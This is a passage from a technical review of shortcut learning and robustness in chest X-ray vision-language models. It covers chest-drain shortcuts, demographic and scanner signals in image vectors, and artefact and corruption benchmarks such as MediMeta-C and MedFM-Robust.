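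The test images came from NIH-CXR14. In one group every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, and in the other none did. The researchers compared the groups using AUROC and an adjusted version of AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that really show the disease, and recall is the share of diseased images that the model flags. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to π, the share of images with the disease, so the adjustment rescales the result:

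adjusted AUPRC = 1 − log(AUPRC) / log(π)

Guessing now scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. If 10% of images show the disease, an AUPRC of 0.32 becomes 0.5.

The adjustment matters because the two groups contain different numbers of pneumothoraces. In the NIH-CXR14 test images that Pedersen and colleagues used, there are 1,692 with drains and 973 without. If both groups share the same 22,931 images without pneumothorax, random guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.069 with drains and 0.041 without. A model with an AUROC of 0.8 in both groups could have AUPRCs of 0.47 and 0.40, but its adjusted values would be almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.71.

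Five of the six models had a higher adjusted AUPRC in the group with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. The exception was CXR-CLIP, but its result isn't evidence of robustness, because it detected pneumothorax too poorly for its performance to fall much when the drain was absent. Its AUROC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 for MedCLIP and MedImageInsight.

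The drain labels may be unreliable. NEATX's drain annotations cover only the images with a pneumothorax. For the rest, Sourget and colleagues trained a CNN to detect drains, but they don't report its accuracy. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a similar detector that found every drain in its NEATX test images and was 97.1% accurate overall, so all its errors were false positives. If 63% of those images had drains, it wrongly flagged about 8% of the images without one. At that rate, a detector could wrongly flag up to 1,800 of 22,931 images.

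These errors matter only if the researchers also divided the images without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain, which their paper leaves unclear. This also affects how to interpret the gap. For example, a model might add 3 points to an X-ray's score whenever it detects a drain. If everyone in the drain group has one, with or without pneumothorax, every score in the group rises by 3 and the ranking stays the same. A better result in that group would then need another explanation, such as larger pneumothoraces. But if most patients without pneumothorax have no drain, the extra points move patients with pneumothorax above them in the ranking, and the gap could come from a shortcut.

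### Why the probabilities cluster around 0.5

For MedCLIP, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP, nearly all the probabilities were close to 0.5, although MedCLIP and CheXzero ranked patients reasonably well. The scoring rule may explain much of the clustering near 0.5. With two texts, softmax gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between the two similarities. In the earlier example, d was 0.06 and the probability was 0.515. Cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2, so the probability can't exceed about 0.88 for any image.

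During training, CLIP-style models multiply the similarities by a learned scale, like t in the sigmoid loss. A scale of 100 would turn the same difference of 0.06 into a probability of 0.998. The AUROC would stay the same because the ranking wouldn't change. Sourget and colleagues describe applying softmax directly to the similarities and don't mention a scale.

They found all six models overconfident. The models' probabilities were near 0.5, and if only about 10% of the images show a pneumothorax, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 overstates the risk about fivefold. Adding a scale would spread the probabilities out, but to make them correct, developers would have to fit the scores to observed frequencies.

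### Are treated pneumothoraces easier to see?

The gap could instead reflect the size of the pneumothorax, since doctors tend to drain larger ones. But a working drain shrinks the pneumothorax, so an X-ray taken afterwards may show only a thin rim of air. Which effect dominates depends on when the hospital took its X-rays.

Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, could check this because medical students at a Munich hospital had recorded the width of each pneumothorax and any chest tube in 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. The researchers used these images to test CheXNet, a CNN trained on NIH-CXR14. The last column of the table shows how well CheXNet separated patients with an untreated pneumothorax from patients with a tube but no pneumothorax.

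| Width of pneumothorax | Share with a tube | AUROC, untreated pneumothorax against tube alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 72.4% | 0.593 (0.542–0.644) |
| 1–2 cm | 76.1% | 0.483 (0.418–0.548) |
| Over 2 cm | 71.6% | 0.550 (0.495–0.605) |

Chest tubes were about equally common at every pneumothorax width, so treated pneumothoraces at this hospital were not larger than untreated ones. Yet CheXNet did no better than chance at distinguishing patients with an untreated pneumothorax more than 2 cm wide from patients with a tube but no pneumothorax. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.88 when only the patients with a pneumothorax had tubes.

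Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* that some patients who had only a chest tube may have had a small remaining pneumothorax that the X-ray didn't show. Some of CheXNet's apparent false alarms could therefore have been right, though only by chance if the air was invisible.

Rueckel and colleagues used 3,062 X-rays from the same Munich collection to compare two further CNNs. Algorithm 1 learned from NIH images, with the edge of the collapsed lung outlined in 47% of the pneumothoraces. Algorithm 2 learned from fewer images, but experts had checked an outline for every pneumothorax. Algorithm 1 had an AUROC of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.601 for those without, while Algorithm 2 had 0.892 and 0.831. The gap therefore shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, although it should have stayed about the same if it came only from easier cases,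 because the test patients were the same. Some shrinkage is natural in a more accurate model, and Algorithm 2 also trained on images from other hospitals and a few from Munich. Still, reliance on tubes as a shortcut explains the result better than a difference in severity does.

This makes the severity explanation less likely for the VLMs too, but it doesn't rule it out. The Munich researchers tested image-only networks on patients lying down, and in the NIH collection, drains may go with larger pneumothoraces. Researchers could check this using the outlines that exist for 2,349 pneumothorax images in NIH-CXR14, to compare how well MedCLIP or CheXzero does on treated and untreated pneumothoraces of equal size.

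### Changing only the drain

Patients with pneumothoraces of equal size can still differ in other ways, so editing only the drain is a stronger test. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, alters the X-ray until a separate drain detector changes its output. An automatically generated mask limits the edit to a small area.

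They trained a small CNN on three sets of NIH images, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. In the 50% set, drains and pneumothorax were unrelated. The last two columns show how much the CNN's average predicted probability of pneumothorax changed after the edit.

| Pneumothoraces with a drain in training | AUROC, same mix of drains | AUROC, balanced test set | Rise when a drain was added | Fall when a drain was removed |
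|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

Adding a drain raised the predicted probability of pneumothorax more when the two were more strongly linked in the training data. This is direct evidence that the CNN used the drain. The 100% set is an artificial extreme, but the effect was still clear at 75%. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* also uses this extreme to study shortcuts.

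Removing a drain had surprisingly little effect, probably because the edits were incomplete. They changed the drain detector's output by only 0.22 on average, while the same method changed a pacemaker detector's output by 0.76 on CheXpert images. Drains are probably harder to remove because they are long and thin and cross the lung, whereas pacemakers are compact. The table therefore probably understates how much the CNN relied on drains.

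An editing program can also learn the association that researchers want to test. *RadEdit* (2023) tries to remove the pneumothorax and leave the drain. In the paper's tests, an earlier method called LANCE removed both. RadEdit avoids this by using outlines of both, so that it can protect the drain while it changes the lung.

There appears to be no published test that adds or removes only a drain and records how a generative VLM's answer changes. The closest method is in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, which covers a region with a black box and measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes:

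Δ = log P(answer | original image) − log P(answer | covered image)

If the probability of the answer falls from 0.8 to 0.4, Δ is 0.69. Keeping the original answer fixed avoids random variation between newly generated texts. The paper reports that boxes give a stronger signal than exact outlines or generated edits. For a drain, this stronger signal could be misleading, because a box around a diagonal tube also covers much of the lung.

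Researchers also can't rely on a generative model's text to find out whether it detected a drain. *CARE-X* (2026) reports that, in a test of tube detection, MedGemma had a sensitivity of 0.99 but a specificity of 0.19, so it reported a tube or other device in about 81% of the images that had none. CheXOne, another chest X-ray model, reported one in every image. The prompt asked the models to identify all visible tubes, lines and devices, which may have made them more likely to name some. But if MedGemma writes "chest tube" and "pneumothorax" about the same X-ray, its mention of a tube is poor evidence that a real tube led it to report pneumothorax.

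### Age, sex and race in the image vectors

Demographic attributes can't be edited out of an X-ray as a drain can, so most of the evidence comes from probes. Sourget and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict patients' sex, race and age from the six models' image vectors for MIMIC-CXR: a linear probe, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) and a small neural network. The k-NN classifier labels an image according to the images with the most similar vectors, and the neural network can combine a vector's numbers in more complicated ways than the linear probe can. Each cell of the table gives the average AUROCs for sex, race and age, in that order.

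| Model | Linear probe | k-NN | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 / 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.75 / 0.80 |
| BioViL | 0.79 / 0.45 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.88 / 0.70 / 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 / 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.86 / 0.67 / 0.78 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 / 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.80 / 0.84 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 0.69 / 0.78 |
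| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 / 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.80 / 0.80 |

The results depend heavily on the probe. With a linear probe, MedCLIP's vectors seem to contain little information about sex, but the small network reaches 0.94. Two-dimensional plots of the vectors were even less informative, showing no clear pattern when the researchers coloured the points by sex, race or age.

CXR-CLIP had some of the highest scores for sex and race, even though it performed close to chance on most diseases. So a model can represent a patient's sex and race without being able to diagnose most diseases. Sourget and colleagues warn that such results don't show that a model uses these attributes as shortcuts.

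Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, obtained higher figures for CheXzero with a linear probe. Its AUROC was 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. These figures don't necessarily contradict the lower ones, because they chose 480 MIMIC-CXR images with equal numbers from each group, used the network's second-to-last layer and reported groups separately. Young adults are also probably easier to recognise than an average age group. Three radiologists who judged the same 480 images did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race.

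### Which patients do the models miss?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the models perform worse for some patients. Sourget and colleagues found gaps mainly between age groups. Differences by sex and race were smaller, except for large differences in both directions for Asian patients, few of whom had each disease. Yang and colleagues report that CheXzero more often misclassified women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy.

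Much of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured performance. Sourget's team ranked patients within each group, while Yang's team counted errors using a single threshold for everyone. Suppose three older patients with a disease score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and three without it score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. If six similar younger patients each score 0.15 lower, the AUROC, which measures ranking, is 1 in both groups. But a threshold of 0.5 misses one of the three younger patients with the disease and none of the older ones.

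Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero also raised fewer false alarms in the groups where it more often missed disease, which supports this explanation because scores shifted downward would produce both effects. Missed diagnoses can harm patients whatever the cause of the shift, but it need not come from a demographic shortcut. The study also found that the diseases were not equally common in all groups, and even a well-calibrated model gives lower scores on average where disease is rarer.

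The two studies also used different data. Sourget's team used 8,950 MIMIC-CXR test images that the models should not have seen in training. Yang's team used 357,167 MIMIC-CXR images, including those CheXzero had trained on, along with four other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Yang's team found similar gaps in those four, so the overlap with the training data can't be the whole explanation.

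Some of the most striking results come from few patients. For tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes in the neck) in PadChest, Yang and colleagues report a difference of 100 percentage points in the share of tubes missed between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Only 163 images showed a tracheostomy tube. If young adults were as common among these images as in the whole collection, about 14 of them came from that group.

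The comparison with radiologists has the same weakness. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero matched or beat three radiologists in overall accuracy, but its error rates differed more between groups than theirs did. About 5% of CheXpert's images are of Black patients, which would mean roughly 36 in this test. The reported p-values, some smaller than 10⁻²⁰⁰, are implausible for so few people. They probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, in which case they provide little evidence about new patients.

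Training on reports instead of labels didn't consistently make the model fairer. Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with an ordinary CNN of similar overall accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on MIMIC-CXR images that neither model had trained on, but generally larger gaps on the other collections. Adding the patient's group to the text, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", narrowed CheXzero's gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

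Researchers can change the demographics stated to a generative model while keeping the rest of the case the same. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* did this for 286 cases from the radiology quiz *Diagnosis Please*, using eight combinations of race and sex for each case, and collected 123,552 responses from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ten differences in accuracy were statistically significant with a basic prompt, but none were when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

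The study concludes that Black patients were disproportionately affected, because they accounted for four of the ten cases in which one of the four racial groups had significantly lower accuracy. This is weak evidence, since Black patients would have had four or more of the ten cases about 22% of the time if each case had been equally likely to fall on any group. Unlike the probes, the experiment measures how models respond to a patient's race and sex in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether they infer these from the pixels.

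## Do scanners, hospitals and image quality affect the answers?

PadChest has an imbalance like the one in the earlier example of two scanners. In the training images that Pedersen and colleagues used, 219 of the 34,439 from Philips scanners show a pneumothorax, compared with 29 of the 34,683 from Imaging Dynamics scanners, which makes the disease more than seven times as common in the Philips images. In the test images, 78 of the 82 pneumothoraces come from Philips scanners, so a program that detected only the scanner's maker would have an AUROC of 0.73 for pneumothorax.

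### Seventeen probes in MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues looked for signs of such shortcuts in MedCLIP's image encoder, a ResNet-50 CNN. They froze the encoder and attached a linear probe to each of its 16 building blocks and one to its final output. Each probe learned to predict the disease, not the scanner, from the features at its depth. The table gives the AUROCs of the last probe.

| Task | All test images | By subgroup |
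|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, NIH-CXR14 | 0.839 | With a drain 0.840, without 0.812 |
| Enlarged heart, PadChest | 0.905 | Imaging Dynamics 0.917, Philips 0.893 |
| Pneumothorax, PadChest | 0.875 | Imaging Dynamics 0.852, Philips 0.801 |

For pneumothorax in PadChest, the AUROC is higher for all the images together than for either scanner alone. This is possible because the overall AUROC also includes pairs in which the diseased and the healthy patient were imaged on different scanners. Based on the published counts, the AUROC for these mixed pairs must be about 0.945. In 95% of them, the diseased patient's image comes from a Philips scanner, so recognising the scanner would help the probe rank the pair correctly.

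An enlarged heart, by comparison, is about equally common in the two makers' images (9.3% and 8.7% in training). For this condition, the same calculation gives 0.905 for mixed pairs, no better than for pairs from a single make. The probe therefore scored higher on mixed pairs only where the scanner predicted the disease, as expected if it used the scanner.

This is still weak evidence. The Philips figure depends on 78 patients with a pneumothorax and the Imaging Dynamics figure on only four, too few to calculate a confidence interval. If the hospital used its Philips machines for sicker patients, the mixed pairs could be easier because of the patients and not the scanners. Even a real shortcut might depend on the "R" in the corner of the Imaging Dynamics images and not on scanner noise. Only the probes learned from PadChest, so MedCLIP's own zero-shot answers may not use the scanner at all.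 A stronger test would be to train the probes on samples with equal pneumothorax rates for both makers, much as Zech and colleagues varied the rates at two hospitals.

Pedersen and colleagues also measured confidence at each depth of the network, meaning how far the predicted probability was from 0.5. In earlier experiments by Boland and colleagues, artificial noise across the whole image raised confidence in a network's early layers, while a small red square raised it in later ones. Pedersen and colleagues therefore expected scanner noise to affect confidence in early layers and drains to affect it in later ones.

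Their curves roughly match this. For pneumothorax in the NIH images, confidence stayed low until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for patients without one. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. For pneumothorax in PadChest, confidence rose at block 3. For an enlarged heart, the four groups of patients ended close together, at about 0.23 to 0.28.

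But the late rise could come from either the drain or the edge of the collapsed lung, because both are small local features. High confidence in PadChest also doesn't require a shortcut. Only 0.4% of those images show a pneumothorax, so a probe that gave every image a probability of 0.004 would have a confidence of 0.496 without using the image.

The gap between patients with and without drains was 0.028, much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in a CNN. This is weak evidence against a drain shortcut because, as with the zero-shot models, such a shortcut might not change the ranking within a group whose patients all have the same drain status.

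The drain labels are also unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues present five images that stood out in their manual inspection. Three show a drain but were automatically labelled "no drain". The other two are a grey rectangle from the NIH collection and a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in PadChest. Because these images were chosen for standing out, three in five isn't an error rate. Of the 22,931 test images without a pneumothorax, 10,494 (46%) were automatically labelled as showing a drain, which seems very high.

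### How much do the vectors reveal about an image's source?

In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) tested more directly for information about where images came from. They trained small contrastive VLMs on PadChest images and reports, then used linear probes on the frozen vectors to predict the origin of images in another collection, OpenI. The probes recovered some of this information.

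OpenI doesn't record which hospital or scanner produced an image, so the researchers used the files' folder names as a substitute. Those folders may instead reflect how somebody organised the collection. The researchers show the probes' accuracy only in a graph. Zech and colleagues' earlier results are much stronger evidence that a network can recognise a hospital.

The researchers tried three ways of removing the folder information. The most effective one changed how the network normalises each image, but it also reduced performance on the medical task the most. This could mean that the network had used the source to predict disease, or that the method also removed useful medical detail.

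They also tested whether a classifier trained at one hospital works at another. Using only NIH labels, they trained a small CNN to recognise seven findings and tested it on CheXpert. When the network was pretrained on everyday photographs, its AUROC was 0.82 with only the last layer retrained and 0.85 with the last block retrained too. When it was pretrained on chest X-rays with BYOL, a method that learns from unlabelled images, the AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.88. This suggests that pretraining on X-rays helps a model transfer between hospitals. But they didn't keep the results of repeated runs, so they make no claim of statistical significance. They also don't report scores on NIH images, so readers can't calculate how much performance fell at the new hospital.

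In a third test, the VLMs had to find the report that belonged to an image. The table shows how often the right report was among the top ten.

| Test collection | Reports to choose from | Chance | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest (same source as training) | 15,000 | 0.07% | 0.26% |
| OpenI (different source) | 6,800 | 0.15% | 0.22% |

The result for OpenI is close to chance, but the models also found the right report for fewer than three images in a thousand on PadChest, which comes from their own hospital. Because they could barely match images to reports there, the results can't show how much of this ability carries over to another hospital. The test also counts a report as wrong if it has the same wording as the right one but belongs to another patient.

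Other figures in the paper raise doubts about its evaluation. A supplementary table gives a success rate of 1.3% for the top ten reports in OpenI, about six times the main result, with no explanation for the difference. CheXzero's average AUROC on CheXpert is 0.56, although Yang and colleagues found that the model matched or beat three radiologists on images from that collection. It would therefore be wrong to treat the study as a measurement of how much performance VLMs lose between hospitals.

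### What ordinary photographs reveal about cameras

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and better controlled study of hidden traces, but none of its results are medical. It tested whether encoders for everyday photographs can recognise how an image was taken and processed. The table shows how often a linear classifier identified each of four properties from the vectors of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

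| Property | Options | Random guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of JPEG compression | 6 | 17% | 37.3% |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33% | 63.4% |
| Camera maker | 9 | 11% | 23.8% |
| Lens aperture | 17 | 6% | 11.9% |

The network did about twice as well as guessing on each property, although nobody had trained it to recognise any of them. To find out why, the researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 different JPEG settings and trained new networks. When the settings were unrelated to the objects, the networks could hardly tell the settings apart. When each kind of object tended to have its own setting, the networks learned to recognise the settings and became worse at recognising objects in the original photographs. They also became better at recognising resizing and camera makers, which the researchers had not linked to the objects. A correlation between objects and one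 trace can therefore make a network more sensitive to other traces.

Training with captions had a similar effect. The researchers trained CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million web images, in which the topic of the caption was strongly, moderately or weakly linked to the camera and its settings. The stronger the link, the more the camera interfered with the models' ability to find pictures of the same subject.

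Their test for interference would be useful in medicine. It classifies an image by finding the most similar examples, and varies only how those examples were processed. In one version, examples of the right object share the test image's processing, and in the other, examples of the wrong objects do. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy differed between the two versions by 4.2 percentage points for resizing and 2.7 points for compression. A medical version could process X-rays with pneumothorax one way and those without it another, then swap the two.

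Resizing is especially relevant to MedGemma because its software brings every X-ray to the same size. If two hospitals store their X-rays at different sizes, the software shrinks them by different amounts and may leave different traces. Google developed MedGemma's encoder from SigLIP and kept SigLIP's original data as most of the training mixture. SigLIP belongs to a group of contrastive models that were among the most sensitive in this study. MedGemma's encoder may have inherited this sensitivity, but the study tested the general SigLIP on photographs, not MedGemma's encoder.

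DINOv2, the method behind MAIRA-2's encoder, produced one of the least sensitive models. The researchers attribute this to its training goal, which doesn't use labels or captions. DINOv2's training also alters colours, blurs images and converts some to grey, and the same changes made the researchers' own ResNet-50 less sensitive. Altering colours may help less with X-rays, which are already grey.

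### Noise, motion and poor image quality

Artefacts caused by the scanner or the patient can also make signs of disease harder to see. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) measured how such artefacts affect MedGemma, BiomedCLIP and several general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They used 200 brain MRI images, 200 chest X-rays and 200 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. Half of each set showed disease.

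The researchers altered the images with noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. At the weak setting, the images were still interpretable. At the strong setting, they were meant to be unusable, and the correct response was to report poor quality.

| Images | Accuracy on originals | Relative change with weak artefacts | Unusable images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
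| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

Some results differ greatly from these averages. Weak noise lowered BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 76.0% to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Cropping raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on brain MRI by 13.3% in relative terms, or about 17 more correct answers out of 200. The researchers suggest that cropping removed empty background and made the tumour more prominent.

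MedGemma classified most of the original images as normal, so its accuracy was poor even before the researchers added artifacts. When prompted to reason step by step about chest X-rays, it gave reasoning that contradicted its conclusion in 20.4% of answers on the original images and 42.7% after weak motion artifacts were added. A plausible description in MedGemma's text is therefore poor evidence of what determined its final answer.

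Some of the losses reflect refusals and comments about poor image quality, which Cheng and colleagues counted as wrong answers, rather than a failure to recognise disease. On chest X-rays with weak motion, GPT-4o detected 80.9% of disease when it had to answer in one word but 33.1% when it reasoned step by step. The researchers attribute this kind of decline to more frequent refusals. Prompt wording also affected whether models flagged unusable images. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of MRI scans with strong noise when given an open prompt, but 5.1% when the prompt restricted its answer to a category.

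Another problem with the chest X-rays is that the normal and pneumonia images came from children aged one to five at a hospital in Guangzhou, while the COVID-19 images came from other public collections. DeGrave and colleagues had criticised this design. Noise could lower a model's accuracy by hiding signs of pneumonia or differences between the sources.

Cheng and colleagues also used retinal photographs with naturally occurring defects, from a collection covering 147 Chinese hospitals. MedGemma had the largest losses on the poorer photographs, with relative drops of 41% in accuracy and 77.5% in specificity. But it also flagged 78% of the unusable photographs, more than any other model. If it also flagged many of the poor but usable ones, some of the answers counted as errors were warnings about quality. The good and poor photographs also show different patients, so the poorer set may contain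 harder cases.

### When a stable score means a constant answer

*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) tested contrastive models on a wider range of image corruptions. Its benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies seven corruptions at five levels of severity. These are two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and changes in brightness, contrast and pixelation. The benchmark covers blood cells, breast images, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and OCT scans. The paper combined it with MedMNIST-C, an existing benchmark of smaller images.

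They also built RobustMedCLIP by training BiomedCLIP further on 10% of the clean training images from each type. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices, here about 1% of the model. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean images, followed by average accuracy on corrupted ones.

| Model | Chest X-rays, MediMeta-C | Chest X-rays, MedMNIST-C | Breast images, MedMNIST-C |
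|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.5% / 37.0% | 56.3% / 48.0% | 66.0% / 56.1% |
| MedCLIP | 41.0% / 38.7% | 80.1% / 53.4% | 56.4% / 56.8% |
| BiomedCLIP | 37.5% / 38.0% | 52.6% / 41.2% | 73.1% / 71.7% |
| UniMedCLIP | 37.5% / 38.6% | 37.7% / 45.9% | 73.1% / 73.1% |
| RobustMedCLIP | 60.9% / 50.8% | 87.0% / 68.0% | 74.4% / 65.7% |

UniMedCLIP's accuracy on the breast images was 73.08% when they were clean and exactly the same under each of the seven corruptions, probably because it gave every image the same answer, which was right for 114 of the 156. On the MediMeta-C chest X-rays, three models scored exactly 37.50% on clean images, or 234 of 624, which also suggests a constant answer. Stable accuracy under corruption isn't evidence of robustness if a model couldn't recognise disease in the clean images.

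The benchmark's main measure doesn't correct for this. It expresses a model's total error on corrupted images as a percentage of CLIP's error on the same images, so CLIP always scores 100 and lower scores are better. On noisy breast images, UniMedCLIP's error was 26.9% and CLIP's was 35.6%, so UniMedCLIP scored 75.5. Averaged over all the corruptions, UniMedCLIP had the best robustness score, 64.7 compared with RobustMedCLIP's 78.7, even though it probably ignored the differences between the images.

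RobustMedCLIP was more accurate than the other models on corrupted chest X-rays, but it also lost accuracy as image quality fell. On the smaller chest X-rays, Gaussian noise reduced its accuracy from 87.0% to 40.8%. Its higher average accuracy shows that a little training on the task helps, but not that the training made the model less sensitive to noise, since the original BiomedCLIP had little accuracy to lose.

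### Different tasks, different losses

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included generative models and corruptions specific to medicine, such as metal streaks in CT and scattered radiation in X-rays. Its 40 corruptions cover eight types of imaging. Cui, Huang and colleagues adjusted each corruption to make the severity comparable, using SSIM, a measure of similarity between two images that is 1 when they are identical. The mildest level had an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98 and the most severe had 0.50 to 0.59, though some corruptions never reached the most severe level.

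The models answered questions, wrote captions and drew boxes around structures named in a prompt, with 500 examples for each task. On questions, MedGemma's accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points, the smallest loss of the five models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points. The paper doesn't explain this loss or how refusals, which had affected Cheng's results, were counted.

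The models were much less robust at drawing boxes. The researchers first trained the medical models for this task with LoRA. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the reference box was at least half the area the two covered together. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on corrupted ones, and MedGemma 1.5's fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. Compression and noise did the most damage.

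Cui and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves performance on a task but makes models less robust. Their comparison doesn't establish this for VLMs, because only the box-drawing models had extra training, and drawing boxes is a different task from answering questions. A box requires an exact position, whereas a model can often answer a question from a rough impression of the image or from the question's wording. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the task, they would have to test the same task with and without fine-tuning, or with different kinds of it. They did compare kinds of fine-tuning for segmentation models, which outline structures and don't write text. Models fine-tuned with LoRA lost nearly twice as much accuracy as those with all their parameters trained.

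The captions hardly changed, with losses below 0.025 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. The models may simply have produced similar standard phrases whatever the image quality. MedGemma's small loss on questions is similarly ambiguous, because a model that answers from its text prior rather than the image would be unaffected by noise. MedGemma was also the least robust model on retinal photographs in Cheng's results but the most robust on questions here, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of test.

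### Why resisting noise doesn't rule out shortcuts

Suppose one model recognises pneumothorax only from the edge of the collapsed lung and another only from the chest drain. In the first test set, half the patients have a pneumothorax, and nearly all of those have a drain. The second set contains no drains. The numbers below are invented.

| What the model uses | Clean images | Noisy images | Clean images without drains |
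|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the lung | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Chest drain | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Noise hides the thin edge of the lung in some patients but leaves the drain visible. A noise benchmark would therefore favour the model that uses the drain, although that model is useless for untreated patients, who have no drain. A different cue could reverse the result. A model that recognises a scanner by its faint noise pattern might fail as soon as the image is blurred, even if the disease is still easy to see.

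Standard corruption tests also alter images of diseased and healthy patients in the same way. If every image gets the same noise, a model can't use the noise to predict the diagnosis. Researchers can expose a shortcut only by changing the relationship between the cue and the disease, as Zech and colleagues did by varying the pneumonia rates at two hospitals.

The two properties can still overlap. Stojnić and colleagues used blur and colour changes in training to make a ResNet-50 less sensitive to processing traces. Its accuracy rose only slightly on corrupted photographs, from 44.2% to 45.0%, and more on sketches of the same objects, from 26.4% to 30.0%.

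### What a fair test requires

In *SURE-VQA* (2024), Kim-Celine Kahl and colleagues set out three requirements for testing medical question answering. Researchers should test models on differences that occur in real medical data, because robustness to artificial changes may not carry over. They should also score an answer's meaning, not just its overlap with a reference text, and report simple baselines, including a model that receives no image.

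The last requirement would have exposed the problem with UniMedCLIP's stable score, because a row for a program that always gives the same answer would have shown 73.08% in every column. Interpreting MedGemma's 3.1-point loss requires its accuracy on the same questions without an image. If that accuracy is close to its score with a clean image, the image adds little to the score, and noise can remove only that small benefit.

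In real data, several things change at once. A new hospital may have different scanners, but also sicker patients, a different disease rate and radiologists who label images differently, so researchers can't conclude from a fall in accuracy there that the scanner caused it. The cleanest comparison would image the same patients on two scanners within a short time, but repeating an X-ray for research exposes people to extra radiation. Researchers could instead process one scanner's raw data in two ways, or compare images matched by disease, severity and view.

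Kahl and colleagues also found that no fine-tuning method was consistently the most robust, and that results depended more on the type of shift than on the method. This is a reason not to generalise from the large LoRA losses in MedFM-Robust. A hospital that plans to replace its scanners would learn more from testing the model on images from the new machines than from these published results, provided the test includes enough patients with disease from each machine to compare the model's performance between machines.

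## What happens when text or drawn marks appear in the image?

An ordinary image classifier, such as a CNN, can use writing on an X-ray only as a visual pattern, without access to its meaning. If "PORTABLE" often appears on X-rays of patients with pneumonia, a CNN can learn to associate the shape of the word with the pneumonia label, just as it can with a metal marker. If someone printed the name of a disease on an X-ray and no training image had carried that name, the CNN would have learned no connection between the two.

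A generative VLM can learn the same visual pattern, but it can also read the word. Its language model processes the image tokens together with the prompt, so a disease name printed on the image can influence the answer much as the same name in the prompt would. This can happen even if none of the X-rays in its training data had such text.

### How a generative model reads

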